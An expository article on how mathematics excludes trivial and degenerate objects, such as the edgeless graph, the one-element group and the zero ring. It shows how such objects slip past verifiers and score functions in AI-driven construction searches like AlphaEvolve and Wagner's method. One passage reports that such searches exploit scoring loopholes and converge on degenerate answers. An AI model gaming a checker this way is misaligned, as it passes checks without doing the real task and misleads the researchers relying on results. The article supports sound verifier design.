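# Excluding trivial and degenerate answers from mathematics problems set for AI systems

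## What trivial and degenerate objects are, and how mathematics excludes them

A construction problem in mathematics asks for an explicit object, such as a graph, a polynomial or a set of points, with stated properties. The smallest and emptiest objects of a kind often have those properties for uninteresting reasons. Mathematicians know to ignore such answers and seldom state this exclusion. Researchers now give AI systems many construction problems, often with a computer program to check the answers, and the exclusion can be missing from both the problem and the program.

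A graph is a set of points (vertices) together with lines (edges) that join some pairs of them. Suppose, for example, that the task is to find a graph on 50 vertices that contains no triangle and no cycle of length four. A graph with no edges has no cycles, so it is a correct answer, but a worthless one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) also asks for as many edges as possible. The best answer is then the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 edges, with seven meeting at each vertex. The edgeless graph still contains no forbidden cycles, but it now ranks last among the graphs that meet that condition.

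### Trivial, degenerate and vacuous

A trivial object is the smallest or simplest object of its kind, such as the group with one element or the function that is zero everywhere. The word has no rigorous definition, and what counts as trivial depends on the problem. Mathematicians often state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no nontrivial integer solutions for n greater than 2. The word "nontrivial" excludes familiar solutions such as those with a = 0 and b = c, which exist for every n.

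A degenerate object satisfies a definition only as a limiting case. Three points on one line form a triangle of area zero, and a polygon can have vertices so close together that it is hardly a polygon. Degenerate objects are harder to exclude than trivial ones because a rule that excludes them can still allow objects that are nearly degenerate. For example, requiring that a triangle's three corners not lie on a line excludes the flat triangle but allows one whose height is a billionth of its base.

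A vacuous truth is a statement about all members of a collection that holds because the collection is empty. Every triangle in a graph with no edges has a red side, because the graph has no triangles to be exceptions. For the same reason, every triangle in the graph has no red side. The two statements do not conflict, and neither carries any information about the graph.

| Object | Properties it has for free | Usual convention |
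|---|---|---|
| Null graph (no vertices) | No cycles; planar (drawable without crossings); complete and edgeless at once | Many authors require at least one vertex; others admit it and list exceptions |
| Edgeless graph (vertices, no edges) | No cycles; planar; one colour is enough to colour it | A graph like any other; authors exclude it by asking for edges or connectedness |
| One-element group | Commutative; satisfies every equation between its elements | A group, but not a simple group |
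| Zero ring (one element, so 0 = 1) | Satisfies every equation; every element has an inverse | A ring to most authors, but not a field |
| Constant function | Continuous, bounded, periodic; derivative zero | A function; authors write "nonconstant" where it matters |
| Coincident points | All distances equal; all on one line and on one circle | Authors write "distinct", or fix a smallest distance |

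The edgeless graph is a regular source of false counterexamples in computer searches on graph conjectures. One-element structures cause similar trouble in algebra, where, as nLab's *trivial algebra* records, every kind of structure has a one-element example. (nLab is a collaborative wiki on category theory and the mathematics around it.)

### Why some definitions leave out the smallest case

The best-known example is the exclusion of 1 from the prime numbers. The usual reason is unique factorisation. Apart from the order of the factors, 6 has only one factorisation into primes, 2 · 3. If 1 were prime, 1 · 2 · 3 and 1 · 1 · 2 · 3 would also be prime factorisations of 6.

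That reason is weaker than it looks. Caldwell and Xiong (2012), in *What is the smallest prime?*, point out that whether 1 is prime is a matter of definition, not proof, and that mathematicians who counted 1 as prime amended the theorem. They required the primes in a factorisation to satisfy 1 < p₁ < p₂ < … < pₖ, which adds two characters to the condition. Arthur Cayley, in the ninth edition of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, listed 1 among the primes and then stated the theorem for primes other than 1.

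Work in larger number systems pushed mathematicians to settle whether 1 is prime. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers and i is the square root of −1. Four of them, 1, −1, i and −i, have a multiplicative inverse in the system and are called units. The number 5 equals both (2 + i)(2 − i) and (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i), but these factorisations differ only by units, since 1 + 2i is i times 2 − i. Any factorisation can be rewritten with units in this way without changing in substance. The Gaussian integers also have no natural order, so a definition of their primes cannot start from "numbers greater than 1". Caldwell explains in *Why is the number one not prime?* that mathematicians therefore have to identify the units before they can define primes. In the ordinary integers 1 is a unit, so it is not a prime.

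The convention that 1 is not a prime took a long time to settle. Euclid did not count 1 as a number, so for him the question did not arise. The number theorist V. A. Lebesgue excluded 1 from the primes in 1856, included it in 1859 and excluded it again in 1864. G. H. Hardy's textbook *A Course of Pure Mathematics* began its list of primes with 1 in six editions, up to 1933, and with 2 from 1938. Caldwell and Xiong noticed that Hardy and his editors overlooked another passage, which gives a decimal whose nth digit is 1 exactly when n is prime. The decimal's first digit is still 1 in the 2008 printing. Goldbach also counted 1 as a prime in his letter to Euler on sums of primes, so a solver who took a problem about such sums from the letter and applied the modern definition would be working on a different problem.

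Group theory similarly excludes the one-element group from the simple groups. A group is a set with an operation that has an identity and inverses, such as the rotations of a square. Some of a group's subgroups, called normal subgroups, allow a kind of division that produces another group, the quotient. nLab's *simple group* defines a simple group as one with exactly two normal subgroups, itself and the one-element subgroup. In the one-element group these two coincide, so it has only one normal subgroup and is not simple. A definition that required "at most two" would include it.

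The word "exactly" is needed for a uniqueness theorem to hold. Any finite group G has a chain of subgroups 1 = G₀ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Gₙ = G in which each is normal in the next and each quotient is simple. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, all such chains for a given group have the same length and the same quotients, up to order. For example, every such chain for the cyclic group with six elements has one quotient with two elements and one with three. If the one-element group counted as simple, a chain could repeat a subgroup any number of times, adding a one-element quotient each time, and the length would no longer be fixed. *The Jordan-Hölder Theorem*, an exposition hosted by Columbia University, explicitly compares the theorem with unique prime factorisation.

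nLab's *too simple to be simple* gives the general pattern as a slogan: "A trivial object is too simple to be simple." Older definitions often require only that no nontrivial exception exist, and a trivial object passes because it contains nothing that could be an exception. For example, a field is a number system in which one can divide by anything except 0. An older definition requires every element other than 0 to have an inverse, and the zero ring passes because 0 is its only element. The modern definition also requires that 0 have no inverse. The zero ring fails this requirement because 0 = 1 in it, so 0 · 0 = 1 and 0 is its own inverse.

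Denying that the zero ring is a ring is a different and more drastic step. Some authors do this, and nLab objects that it excludes the zero ring too early. Dividing a ring by the whole of itself gives the zero ring, so the theorem that the quotient of a ring by an ideal is always a ring would need an exception. Mathematicians mostly admit the trivial object to the broad class, so that constructions always give a result in that class, and exclude it only from the class of building blocks, where it would make decompositions non-unique.

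### The null graph

The division is less settled for graphs. Whether the null graph, which has no vertices, is connected depends on which of two standard definitions is used. If "connected" means that a path joins any two vertices, the null graph is vacuously connected. The other definition requires a graph to have exactly one component, or separate piece. LibreTexts' *Connectivity* uses this definition and notes that an edgeless graph on n vertices has n components. The null graph therefore has no components and is not connected. The two definitions agree on every graph with at least one vertex, so a textbook can use either without readers noticing a difference.

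nLab's *empty space* argues for the component count in topology, where the same question arises about the space with no points. If that space were connected, any decomposition into connected pieces could include extra copies of it, and decompositions would stop being unique, as factorisations would with 1. Trees supply another argument in the case of graphs. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and a tree with n vertices has n − 1 edges. The null graph would need −1.

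In 1974, Frank Harary and Ronald Read published a paper on the null graph titled *Is the null-graph a pointless concept?*, a pun on "point", their word for a vertex. Wiener (1986), in *The Null-Graph*, a post to the Usenet discussion network, copied out the abstract and some opening lines and described the paper as humorous but serious. Harary and Read present arguments for and against admitting the null graph, survey the literature and note paradoxical properties. They ask only whether there is any point in the null graph, leaving aside whether it exists. According to the abstract, they reach no conclusion.

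Bumby and Latch (1986), in *Categorical Constructions in Graph Theory*, firmly reject the idea that the null graph is pointless. They work in category theory, which studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them, and where the null graph is essential because it is the only graph with exactly one map into every graph. Weisstein's *Null Graph* reports the opposite view from the graph theorist Brendan McKay, who holds that the null graph forces too many exceptions on the subject and quipped that "the only good null graph is a dead null graph." Neither side is mistaken, because category theorists need the null graph as a starting point, while people who count graphs gain little from it and have more exceptions to note.

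Programmers also had to decide whether empty objects count as connected. NetworkX, a widely used Python library for graphs, has an error called NetworkXPointlessConcept for algorithms that cannot use a null graph. NetworkX's *Exceptions* cites Harary and Read's paper as the origin of the name. The library's connectedness test raises this error with the message that connectivity is undefined for the null graph. In rustworkx, another graph library, *is_connected* also raises an error. The library for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has two terms instead. According to the Lean community's *Connected subsets of topological spaces*, in informal mathematics, connected spaces are assumed to be nonempty, so "connected" in the library includes that assumption and "preconnected" omits it.

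These choices affect what a checking program accepts. A checker that calls the NetworkX test stops with an error on the null graph, while one that loops over all pairs of vertices accepts it because there are no pairs to test. The term "empty graph" is also ambiguous. NetworkX uses it for a graph with any number of vertices and no edges, while the rustworkx documentation uses it for the null graph, so a request for a "nonempty graph" may or may not rule out a graph of 50 isolated vertices.

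### Ways to exclude an object

The least conspicuous way to exclude trivial or degenerate objects is by definition. A request for a simple group needs no extra condition to exclude the one-element group, as long as the solver uses the same definition as the author.

A hypothesis excludes trivial or degenerate objects in the problem itself, usually with an adjective such as "nonconstant" or "distinct". Removing such words can have very different effects. In group theory, for example, a nontrivial group with no proper nontrivial subgroup is cyclic of prime order. Without the first "nontrivial", the theorem has one exception, the one-element group. Removing "proper nontrivial" instead makes the theorem vacuously true, because it then applies only to groups with no subgroups, and every group is a subgroup of itself.

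A size threshold excludes every object below a certain size. The Graph Reconstruction Conjecture states that any graph with at least three vertices can be recovered from the collection of all graphs obtained by removing one of its vertices. The threshold is needed because two vertices with an edge and two vertices without one both yield the same collection, two single-vertex graphs. In a construction problem, a threshold is less effective at excluding trivial answers. A minimum of 50 vertices rules out the null graph but still allows the edgeless graph on 50 vertices.

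Normalisation fixes the scale of an object. Without it, the polygon with the smallest perimeter is one that has shrunk to a point, so minimising the perimeter makes sense only when some quantity is fixed, such as an area of 1. The choice of quantity matters, because a polygon of diameter 1 cannot shrink to a point but can still flatten into a line segment.

### Verifiers and score functions

The last way is to build the exclusion into the program that checks the answers. A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed object, while a score function gives it a number that a search tries to raise. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used both in experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. One of his problems concerned Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and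 each column. Each square has a sign, plus or minus, and Bérczi wanted a rule that pairs squares of opposite sign so that they cancel. Such a rule must return the original square when applied twice, and he made this a hard requirement. A rule that leaves every square unchanged meets the requirement but pairs nothing. He also scored the share of squares whose sign changed, and this rule scores zero on that measure.

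In a packing example, Bérczi's score function penalises degenerate arrangements without a separate test. The task is to place equal circles in a unit square and make their radius as large as possible. The program takes the centres and computes the largest radius that fits, which is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance from a centre to a wall, and half the shortest distance between two centres. If two centres coincide, the radius is 0, which is the lowest possible score.

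Penalties take more care. For the 50-vertex problem, Georgiev and colleagues suggest scoring a graph by its number of edges, with a penalty for triangles and four-cycles. If the penalty is one point per forbidden cycle, no illegal graph can beat the best legal one, because deleting an edge from each forbidden cycle gives a legal graph that scores at least as well. If the penalty is below one seventh of a point, an illegal graph can win. Adding an edge to the Hoffman–Singleton graph creates one triangle and six four-cycles, and the seven penalties together come to less than the point gained for the edge. A flat penalty of 100 points for any graph with a forbidden cycle would be worse still. The graph with an edge between every two of its 50 vertices has 1,225 edges and would score 1,125, against 175 for the right answer.

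AlphaEvolve would find that graph quickly. The system keeps a population of programs, each of which produces or searches for objects. In each round, a language model rewrites the better programs, the score function rates the results, and the next round builds on the highest scorers. A convention that the problem leaves unstated affects this selection only if it changes a score. The language model's training data may include the convention, and a user can add advice to the prompt, but both influence only which programs the model proposes. Bérczi found that without a carefully shaped score such searches tend to stall or exploit loopholes, and he ran about ten shorter experiments on each problem partly so that he could close the loopholes between them. A program that reaches a degenerate object has to turn up only once among thousands of proposals, and if it scores highest, later rounds build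 on it.

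## Computer searches for counterexamples to graph-theory conjectures

Many conjectures in graph theory are inequalities between computable quantities of a graph. A single graph that violates the inequality refutes the conjecture, so a program can score each graph by the size of the violation and search for one with a positive score. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, refuted several conjectures this way, and many later programs build on his method. Most of the conjectures concern only connected graphs. This condition makes little difference for some of them, but for others a search without it would end at the edgeless graph.

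### Wagner's method

Wagner represents a graph on n vertices as a string of n(n − 1)/2 digits, one for each pair of vertices, with a 1 if an edge joins the pair and a 0 if not. A neural network makes the decisions one at a time, 171 of them for a graph on 19 vertices. For each decision, the network receives two lists of 171 numbers, one recording the edges accepted so far and the other marking the pair under consideration. It outputs a probability, and the program accepts the edge with that probability.

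The deep cross-entropy method trains the network in rounds. In each round the network produces a large batch of graphs, and the score function rates each finished graph. The program discards all but the best few per cent and adjusts the network's weights to make the decisions that produced those graphs slightly more probable. The very best graphs also stay in the pool for the next round.

Only finished graphs get scores, and the network has no other information about the problem. Unlike the language model in AlphaEvolve, the network starts untrained, so a convention can influence it only through the scores or the way the strings encode graphs.

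### A conjecture that depends on the word "connected"

Wagner's first example came from AutoGraphiX, a program that looks for relations between graph quantities. The conjecture states that every connected graph on n ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

Here μ is the matching number, the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and a 0 elsewhere. For a connected graph, one can find λ₁ by giving each vertex a positive number so that, at every vertex, the numbers on its neighbours add up to the same multiple of its own. The only multiple that works is λ₁.

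On 19 vertices the bound is √18 + 1, or about 5.24. The star, with one centre and 18 leaves, meets it exactly. If each leaf is assigned 1 and the centre √18, then at every vertex the neighbours' numbers add up to √18 times the vertex's own number. All the edges meet at the centre, so μ is 1. The conjecture is therefore that no connected graph on 19 vertices has a smaller sum than the star.

Wagner's search found one that does: two stars with eight leaves each, whose centres are both joined to one extra vertex. With 1 on the leaves, √10 on the two centres and 2 on the extra vertex, the values on each vertex's neighbours add up to √10 times its own value. For a centre, that total is 8 + 2 = 10. So λ₁ is √10, about 3.16. Every edge touches one of the two centres, so μ is 2, and λ₁ + μ is about 5.16.

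The violation is only 0.08, and disconnected graphs do far better:

| Graph on 19 vertices | Connected? | λ₁ | μ | Sum | Shortfall from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeless graph | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.24 |
| One edge and 17 isolated vertices | No | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.24 |
| Two separate stars, with 8 and 9 leaves | No | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Wagner's counterexample | Yes | 3.16 | 2 | 5.16 | 0.08 |
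| Star with 18 leaves | Yes | 4.24 | 1 | 5.24 | 0 |

A rule against edgeless graphs would not fix a search that ignored connectedness, because the graph with one edge would then rank first. A rule against isolated vertices would also fail, since two separate stars still score better than the true counterexample. The conjecture therefore depends on the requirement that the graph be connected. It also needs a minimum size, which the condition n ≥ 3 supplies. The one-vertex graph is connected and has λ₁ = μ = 0, while the bound for n = 1 is 1, so it would otherwise refute the conjecture.

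Wagner describes the reward for this problem as λ₁ + μ, which the search minimizes. That reward alone would lead to the edgeless graph. His pictures of the best graph at successive stages show sparse connected graphs, then trees and finally the double star, so the program must have excluded disconnected graphs by some further rule.

Such a rule has little effect early in the search. If an untrained network accepts each edge about half the time, fewer than one graph in 10,000 has an isolated vertex. The rule matters near the end, because the best permitted graphs are one edge deletion away from forbidden ones. Wagner points out that one can take any connected graph, fix a largest matching and delete other edges for as long as the graph stays connected. This leaves μ unchanged and lowers λ₁, so the best candidates are trees, and deleting any edge of a tree disconnects it.

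The search typically took a few hours on an ordinary PC. Wagner learned afterwards that Dragan Stevanović had already disproved the conjecture with a graph on 600 vertices. Wagner thought the conjecture held up to 18 vertices, but Roucairol and Cazenave (2022), in *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Monte Carlo Search*, then found a tree on 18 vertices whose sum is 5.101, below the bound of 5.123. Stars with seven and eight leaves, linked through an extra vertex as before, give these numbers.

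With seven leaves on each side, the tree has 17 vertices, λ₁ is 3, and the sum and the bound are both 5. The ordinary star also ties at every size. If a program accepts any score above zero, a rounding error in the fifteenth decimal place can make a tie look like a violation. Roucairol and Cazenave therefore confirmed each of their counterexamples with exact symbolic eigenvalues.

Exhaustive generation, where feasible, can prove that a counterexample is the smallest, which a search of this kind cannot do. Jooken (2025), in *Computer-assisted graph theory*, describes the standard program for it, geng, which lists every graph on n vertices up to relabelling and can list only the connected ones. There are about a billion graphs on 11 vertices and 50 trillion on 13, so listing all graphs on 18 vertices is infeasible. But only trees matter for this conjecture, and there are just 123,867 trees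 on 18 vertices, which a companion program can list directly.

### Infinite distances

Wagner next attacked a conjecture by Mustapha Aouchiche and Pierre Hansen about distances. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on a shortest path between them, and the diameter D is the largest distance in the graph. The proximity π is the average distance from the most central vertex to all the others. If ∂₁ ≥ ∂₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the table of distances, the conjecture is that every connected graph on at least four vertices satisfies

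π + ∂ₖ > 0, where k is 2D/3 rounded down.

In a disconnected graph some distances are infinite, so the diameter is not a number, k is undefined and the distance matrix has no eigenvalues. The edgeless graph therefore neither satisfies the inequality nor violates it. This conjecture needs the word "connected" to be meaningful, whereas in the first conjecture the word excludes graphs for which everything is well defined. However, a program has to store something in place of infinity, and if it stores 0 or some large number, the eigenvalues exist and the disconnected graph gets a score.

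Requiring a connected graph does not remove every undefined case. In a complete graph, where an edge joins every two vertices, the diameter D is 1, so 2D/3 rounds down to 0, and there is no eigenvalue ∂₀. A Python program that keeps the eigenvalues in a list would normally read ∂ₖ from position k − 1. For k = 0 that is position −1, which Python treats as the last entry. The last distance eigenvalue of a complete graph is −1 and its proximity is 1, so the sum is 0 and the strict inequality appears to fail. The conjecture does not mention this case, presumably because no reader would want it, and a checker without a test for D = 1 would accept the complete graph as a counterexample.

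The real counterexample is large. Wagner's search ran for a few days on graphs with 30 vertices and did not find one, but its best graphs all had a long path with a star near the middle. He enlarged that pattern by hand and found that a path of 13 vertices, with 190 leaves attached next to its midpoint, violates the inequality. The rounding in k had made graphs of different diameters score alike, so Roucairol and Cazenave replaced the score with a smoother one and found a counterexample of this size by computer. It violates the inequality by only about 0.000285, so a tolerance of 0.001, which might seem a sensible guard against rounding errors, would have rejected it.

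### Bounds that are undefined at isolated vertices

In *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024), Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues ran the largest test of Wagner's method on a single family of conjectures. They rewrote his program to run in minutes instead of hours and applied it to 68 conjectured upper bounds on the Laplacian spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with each vertex's degree (its number of edges) on the diagonal and −1 for each edge.

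The reimplementation disproved 25 of the bounds, mostly with graphs on 20 vertices. Many of the counterexamples had no vertex of degree above four, so Ghebleh and colleagues checked all such graphs on up to 14 vertices and disproved five more bounds. One 12-vertex graph refutes 23 bounds.

Each bound is the maximum, over all vertices or all edges, of a formula in the degree d of a vertex and the average degree m of its neighbours. One example is the maximum of √(4d³/m). An isolated vertex has no neighbours, so m is 0/0 and the formula is undefined. The printed code for this bound first counts the graph's connected components and returns −1,000,000 if there is more than one, so it never applies the formula to an isolated vertex.

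The order of those steps matters. In floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 gives a special value, "not a number", and every greater-than comparison involving it is false. Python's ordinary maximum function, which the code uses, would return this value if the isolated vertex came first in the numbering and ignore it otherwise. Without the test for connectedness, a graph's score could depend on how the program had numbered its vertices.

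Apart from excluding isolated vertices, these bounds do not need to require that the graph be connected. The Laplacian spectral radius of a disconnected graph is the largest among its components, and d and m at a vertex depend only on the component that contains it. If a disconnected graph without isolated vertices violated a bound, its component with the largest radius would be a smaller, connected counterexample. Excluding such graphs therefore does not prevent any bound from being refuted, and allowing them would not produce trivial refutations of the kind in the table.

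Damnjanović, Milivojević and colleagues (2026) used *RLGT*, a newer software framework for such searches, to find new counterexamples to all 25 bounds. They report that other researchers have meanwhile refuted two more with a different search. They state one of the bounds for "any nontrivial connected simple graph", where "nontrivial" excludes the single-vertex graph, which is connected even though its only vertex is isolated.

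Their code handles isolated vertices differently. It replaces any value of d or m below 1 with 1, so that every formula has a value, and then sets the score of each disconnected graph to −10. Even without that last step, the edgeless graph would not count as a counterexample to the bounds that are maxima over vertices. All the formulas give 2 when d = m = 1, and the spectral radius of the edgeless graph is 0, so it would score −2.

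The last step is essential for the bounds that are maxima over edges. The code starts the maximum at minus infinity and updates it with each edge. For an edgeless graph it stays at minus infinity, so the violation is 0 − (−∞), or plus infinity. The edgeless graph would therefore have the best possible score on every one of these bounds if the final lines did not replace that score with −10.

### What conjecture-making programs assume

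AutoGraphiX, by Gilles Caporossi and Pierre Hansen, searches only connected graphs. For each number of vertices, it looks for the graph that maximizes or minimizes an expression, then proposes a formula for the extreme value. The eigenvalue conjecture is therefore stated for connected graphs because those are the ones the program searches. Disconnected graphs, such as the edgeless one, could not have affected the formula.

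Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the mid-1980s, generates inequalities between graph quantities and tests them on a database of known graphs. According to *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms* (Roucairol and Cazenave, 2024), it drops inequalities that some graph in the database violates and those that follow from known results. The remaining inequalities went to mathematicians in a file called *Written on the Wall*, which has almost 1,000 conjectures.

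A conjecture that fails for a trivial graph in the database is therefore never published. If the database lacks that graph, the conjecture may be published without any warning of the exception. Conjecture 322 is about all triangle-free graphs, but it uses the eigenvalues of the distance matrix, so it must tacitly be limited to connected ones. Others use a "gravity matrix", whose entry for two vertices is the product of their degrees divided by n − 1 and by their distance. The entry is defined as 0 when no path joins the vertices, so the matrix also covers disconnected graphs. Whether a Graffiti conjecture includes disconnected graphs depends on which quantities it uses, so a solver has to check each conjecture.

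The 68 Laplacian bounds also passed a test before publication. They came from a set of 1,499 computer-generated formulas, of which 487 held for all connected graphs on up to nine vertices and for two special families. A four-vertex counterexample to a formula that passed would suggest that the formula was copied incorrectly.

### Keeping disconnected graphs out

The simplest approach is to search among all graphs and reject unsuitable ones afterwards. Roucairol and Cazenave did this in 2024 for two Graffiti conjectures about restricted classes of graphs, checking the graph's class only at the end. This works if the best graph overall has a fair chance of being permitted. It would fail for the eigenvalue conjecture, because the search would find the edgeless graph every time and the check would reject it.

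A penalty in the score function acts during the search. With the cross-entropy method, its exact size hardly matters because the scores are used only to select the best graphs in each batch. The −1,000,000 used by Ghebleh and colleagues and the −10 used by Damnjanović and colleagues both prevent false counterexamples because they are negative, but they produce different rankings. For example, one of the bounds is the maximum of m²/d + m. For the star on 16 vertices, this gives 240 at a leaf, while the spectral radius is 16, so the star scores −224. With a penalty of −10, every disconnected graph ranks above the star. The searches on 16 vertices still succeeded, since neither disconnected graphs nor connected graphs with such low scores are likely to be among the best in a batch.

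Damnjanović and colleagues also tried two other learning methods, REINFORCE and PPO, which use the scores themselves: the reward at each step is the change in score. Removing one edge can then lower the score by 10 points if it disconnects the graph, or by 2,000 with the larger penalty in two of their other examples, while an improvement between connected graphs may raise it by only a fraction of a point. They suggest that such penalties could destabilise the training. Both methods did poorly when the program decided on the edges in a fixed order. In games where the network can change edges in an existing graph, the results were reliable only when each game began from a cycle, which stays connected after the loss of any one edge.

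Angileri, Lombardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework*, leave it to the user to exclude trivial and degenerate answers. They provide four games for building graphs, and the user supplies the score function. The games can forbid loops (edges from a vertex to itself) but have no rule against disconnected graphs, so the score function has to handle those. One option checks for a counterexample after every move instead of only at the end, which saves time but makes every intermediate graph a candidate. If the user starts from the edgeless graph and scores the eigenvalue conjecture without a penalty for disconnected graphs, the first check reports a counterexample. The games start from the complete graph by default, which avoids this problem, but the eigenvalue in the distance conjecture is undefined for that graph.

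The third approach builds only connected graphs. Roucairol and Cazenave start from a single vertex and add edges one at a time, joining each new vertex to an existing one. Vito and Stefanus (2023), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo search for conjecture refutation in graph theory*, use three moves: attach a leaf, insert a vertex in the middle of an edge, or join two existing vertices. None of these moves can disconnect a connected graph, and without the third move a tree remains a tree. The search therefore needs no penalty and spends no time on excluded graphs. Vito and Stefanus's program refuted the eigenvalue conjecture in 46 seconds.

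A search restricted to connected graphs cannot find disconnected counterexamples, even where they are legitimate. Graffiti's conjecture 137 states that, for "any graph", the second-largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is at most the harmonic, which is the sum over all edges of 2 divided by the total degree of the edge's two ends. Vito and Stefanus refuted it with a tree on 35 vertices. Two separate stars with 14 leaves each also refute it, with 30 vertices in total. Both stars have largest eigenvalue √14, so the second-largest eigenvalue of the whole graph is also √14, about 3.742, while the harmonic is 28 · 2/15, about 3.733. Whether this counterexample counts as degenerate depends on whether "any graph" was meant literally.

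### Counterexamples that were too easy

In 2022 Roucairol and Cazenave had reported a seven-vertex counterexample to Conjecture 137, which their programs found almost instantly. It was wrong because they had taken the definition of the harmonic from a survey that printed 1 instead of 2 in the numerator, which halved every value. With the correct definition, the graph satisfies the inequality comfortably. They withdrew the claim in the 2024 paper and gave a new counterexample with 67 vertices. They compared it with an earlier one on 101 vertices and seem to have overlooked the 35-vertex tree.

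Because of the same misprint, a graph of two vertices joined by an edge counted as a counterexample to Graffiti's conjecture 140. Roucairol and Cazenave also refuted conjecture 290 instantly with the survey's version of the gravity matrix, but could not refute it with the original version. This contrast led them to check the definitions.

Conjecture 322 is harder to settle. It compares two quantities for triangle-free graphs, Inverse Even and the "range" of the distance eigenvalues. Inverse Even is the sum, over all vertices, of 1 divided by the number of vertices at an even distance from that vertex. In a cycle of length four, each vertex has one other vertex at distance 2, so Roucairol and Cazenave give Inverse Even as 4. The distance eigenvalues are 4, 0, −2 and −2. If "range" means the number of different values, as the survey defines it, the range is 3 and the conjecture fails. If it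 has its usual meaning, the largest value minus the smallest, the range is 6 and the inequality holds for this graph.

Roucairol and Cazenave thought it more likely that the definition was wrong than that dozens of articles had missed a four-vertex counterexample. They could not find the original definition of the range, but argued that an open conjecture is false whichever definition is correct, because the 17-vertex cycle refutes conjecture 197 under the usual one. Their argument also depends on an implicit convention about whether a vertex, being at distance 0 from itself, counts among the vertices at even distance from it. If it does, Inverse Even is 2 for the four-cycle, and the inequality holds under both definitions of the range.

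Sometimes an easy counterexample is correct because the conjecture is badly worded. Damnjanović and colleagues tested a conjecture about the energy of a graph, which is the sum of the absolute values of its adjacency eigenvalues. As they state it, the energy is at most twice the matching number times the square root of the largest degree, for every connected graph whose largest degree is between 2 and 5, except the cycles of length 3, 5 and 7. The exceptions should also include the cycle of length 9, which has matching number 4 and energy 11.52, above the bound of 8√2, or about 11.31.

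Their program searched graphs with 14 vertices and found counterexamples that resemble an infinite family earlier researchers had constructed. Its score function does not test for the excluded cycles. That test is unnecessary at 14 vertices, but on seven vertices the same code would accept the seven-cycle, which the conjecture explicitly excludes.

Vito and Stefanus refuted a conjecture about trees with a ten-vertex counterexample, but the conjecture as they state it also fails for the tree with two vertices. It concerns the sum, over all edges of a tree, of 1 divided by the product of the degrees of the edge's two ends. The conjectured bound is that this sum is at most (n + 1)/4 for a tree on n vertices. The two-vertex tree has sum 1, and the bound is 3/4. Their program could not return this tree because it started with a random five-vertex tree and never pruned below that size. The counterexample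 it found consists of two five-vertex paths with an edge between their midpoints. Its sum is 2.778, and the bound is 2.75.

The one-edge tree violates the bound by nine times as much as the ten-vertex tree, but requiring n ≥ 3 would exclude it. The ten-vertex tree belongs to a family that no minimum on n can exclude. Vito and Stefanus built this family by joining the midpoints of k five-vertex paths in a row. For k ≥ 3, the sum exceeds the bound by k/16 − 5/48, which grows without limit.

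## The trivial group and other one-element structures

Algebra problems often ask for a structure that satisfies given equations. A structure with only one element satisfies any equation, because both sides must equal that element, so every such problem has a worthless answer. This answer is easy to exclude, but some sets of equations have no other finite answer, and excluding it then makes the task impossible if the structure must be finite.

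The simplest setting is the magma, a set with one operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation, written ◊, need not be associative or commutative. A law is an equation that must hold for all values of its variables, such as the commutative law x ◊ y = y ◊ x. The law x = y requires all elements to be equal, so no magma with two or more elements satisfies it.

### How Mace4 avoids one-element models

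*Mace4 Reference Manual and Guide* (McCune, 2003) describes Mace4, a program that searches for finite models, meaning finite structures that satisfy a given list of formulas. To search for a model with n elements, the program labels them 0 to n − 1 and sets up an empty n-by-n table for each operation on two elements. It writes out every formula for every combination of elements, then fills in the tables cell by cell, backtracking whenever an entry leads to a contradiction. If it fills all the tables without a contradiction, it has found a model.

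When n = 1, each table has one cell and one possible entry, so any list of equations has a model. The 2003 version of Mace4 skips this case by default and starts at two elements. The 2009 manual for Prover9, the theorem prover that accompanies Mace4, gives 2 as both the default starting size and the smallest size allowed.

A failed search therefore shows only that no model with at least two elements exists in the range searched. If the laws force all elements to be equal, Mace4 finds nothing at any size, and the 2009 version has no default limit on size or time that would end the search.

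The other method is to add a formula stating that two elements differ. McCune's first example is a search for a small noncommutative group. The input is three group axioms and the condition A * B != B * A, where A and B are unspecified elements. Mace4 returns a group with six elements in which A * B is element 3 and B * A is element 4. Without the inequality, it would have returned the two-element group.

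Setting a minimum size for a model does not force its named constants to be different elements, because they can all name one element and leave the rest unnamed. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) uses Mace4 to check that the assumptions behind three proofs about compilers are consistent. Mace4 found models in which all the named constants are the same element, 0. These models were sufficient for that purpose, since any model proves that the assumptions are consistent.

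### When a required violation is enough

A task that asks for a structure satisfying law A and violating law B needs no nontriviality condition. Violating an equation requires values for which its two sides differ, so the structure must have at least two elements. This rules out both the one-element structure and the empty structure.

The magma on {0, 1} with x ◊ y = x shows that the associative law does not imply the commutative law. Both x ◊ (y ◊ z) and (x ◊ y) ◊ z equal x, so the operation is associative, but 0 ◊ 1 = 0 and 1 ◊ 0 = 1, so it is not commutative. The operation ignores its second input, which makes it a poor example of an interesting algebraic structure, but it fully answers the question of whether one law implies the other.

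Finding a nontrivial model of a law is a special case of the same task, since the model must satisfy the law and violate x = y.

The rule works only if the statement to be violated is an equation that must hold for all values. Requiring that some feature be absent instead lets trivial answers through. The one-element group satisfies "no element other than the identity is its own inverse", just as the edgeless graph satisfies the condition that a graph have no triangles.

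### The Equational Theories Project

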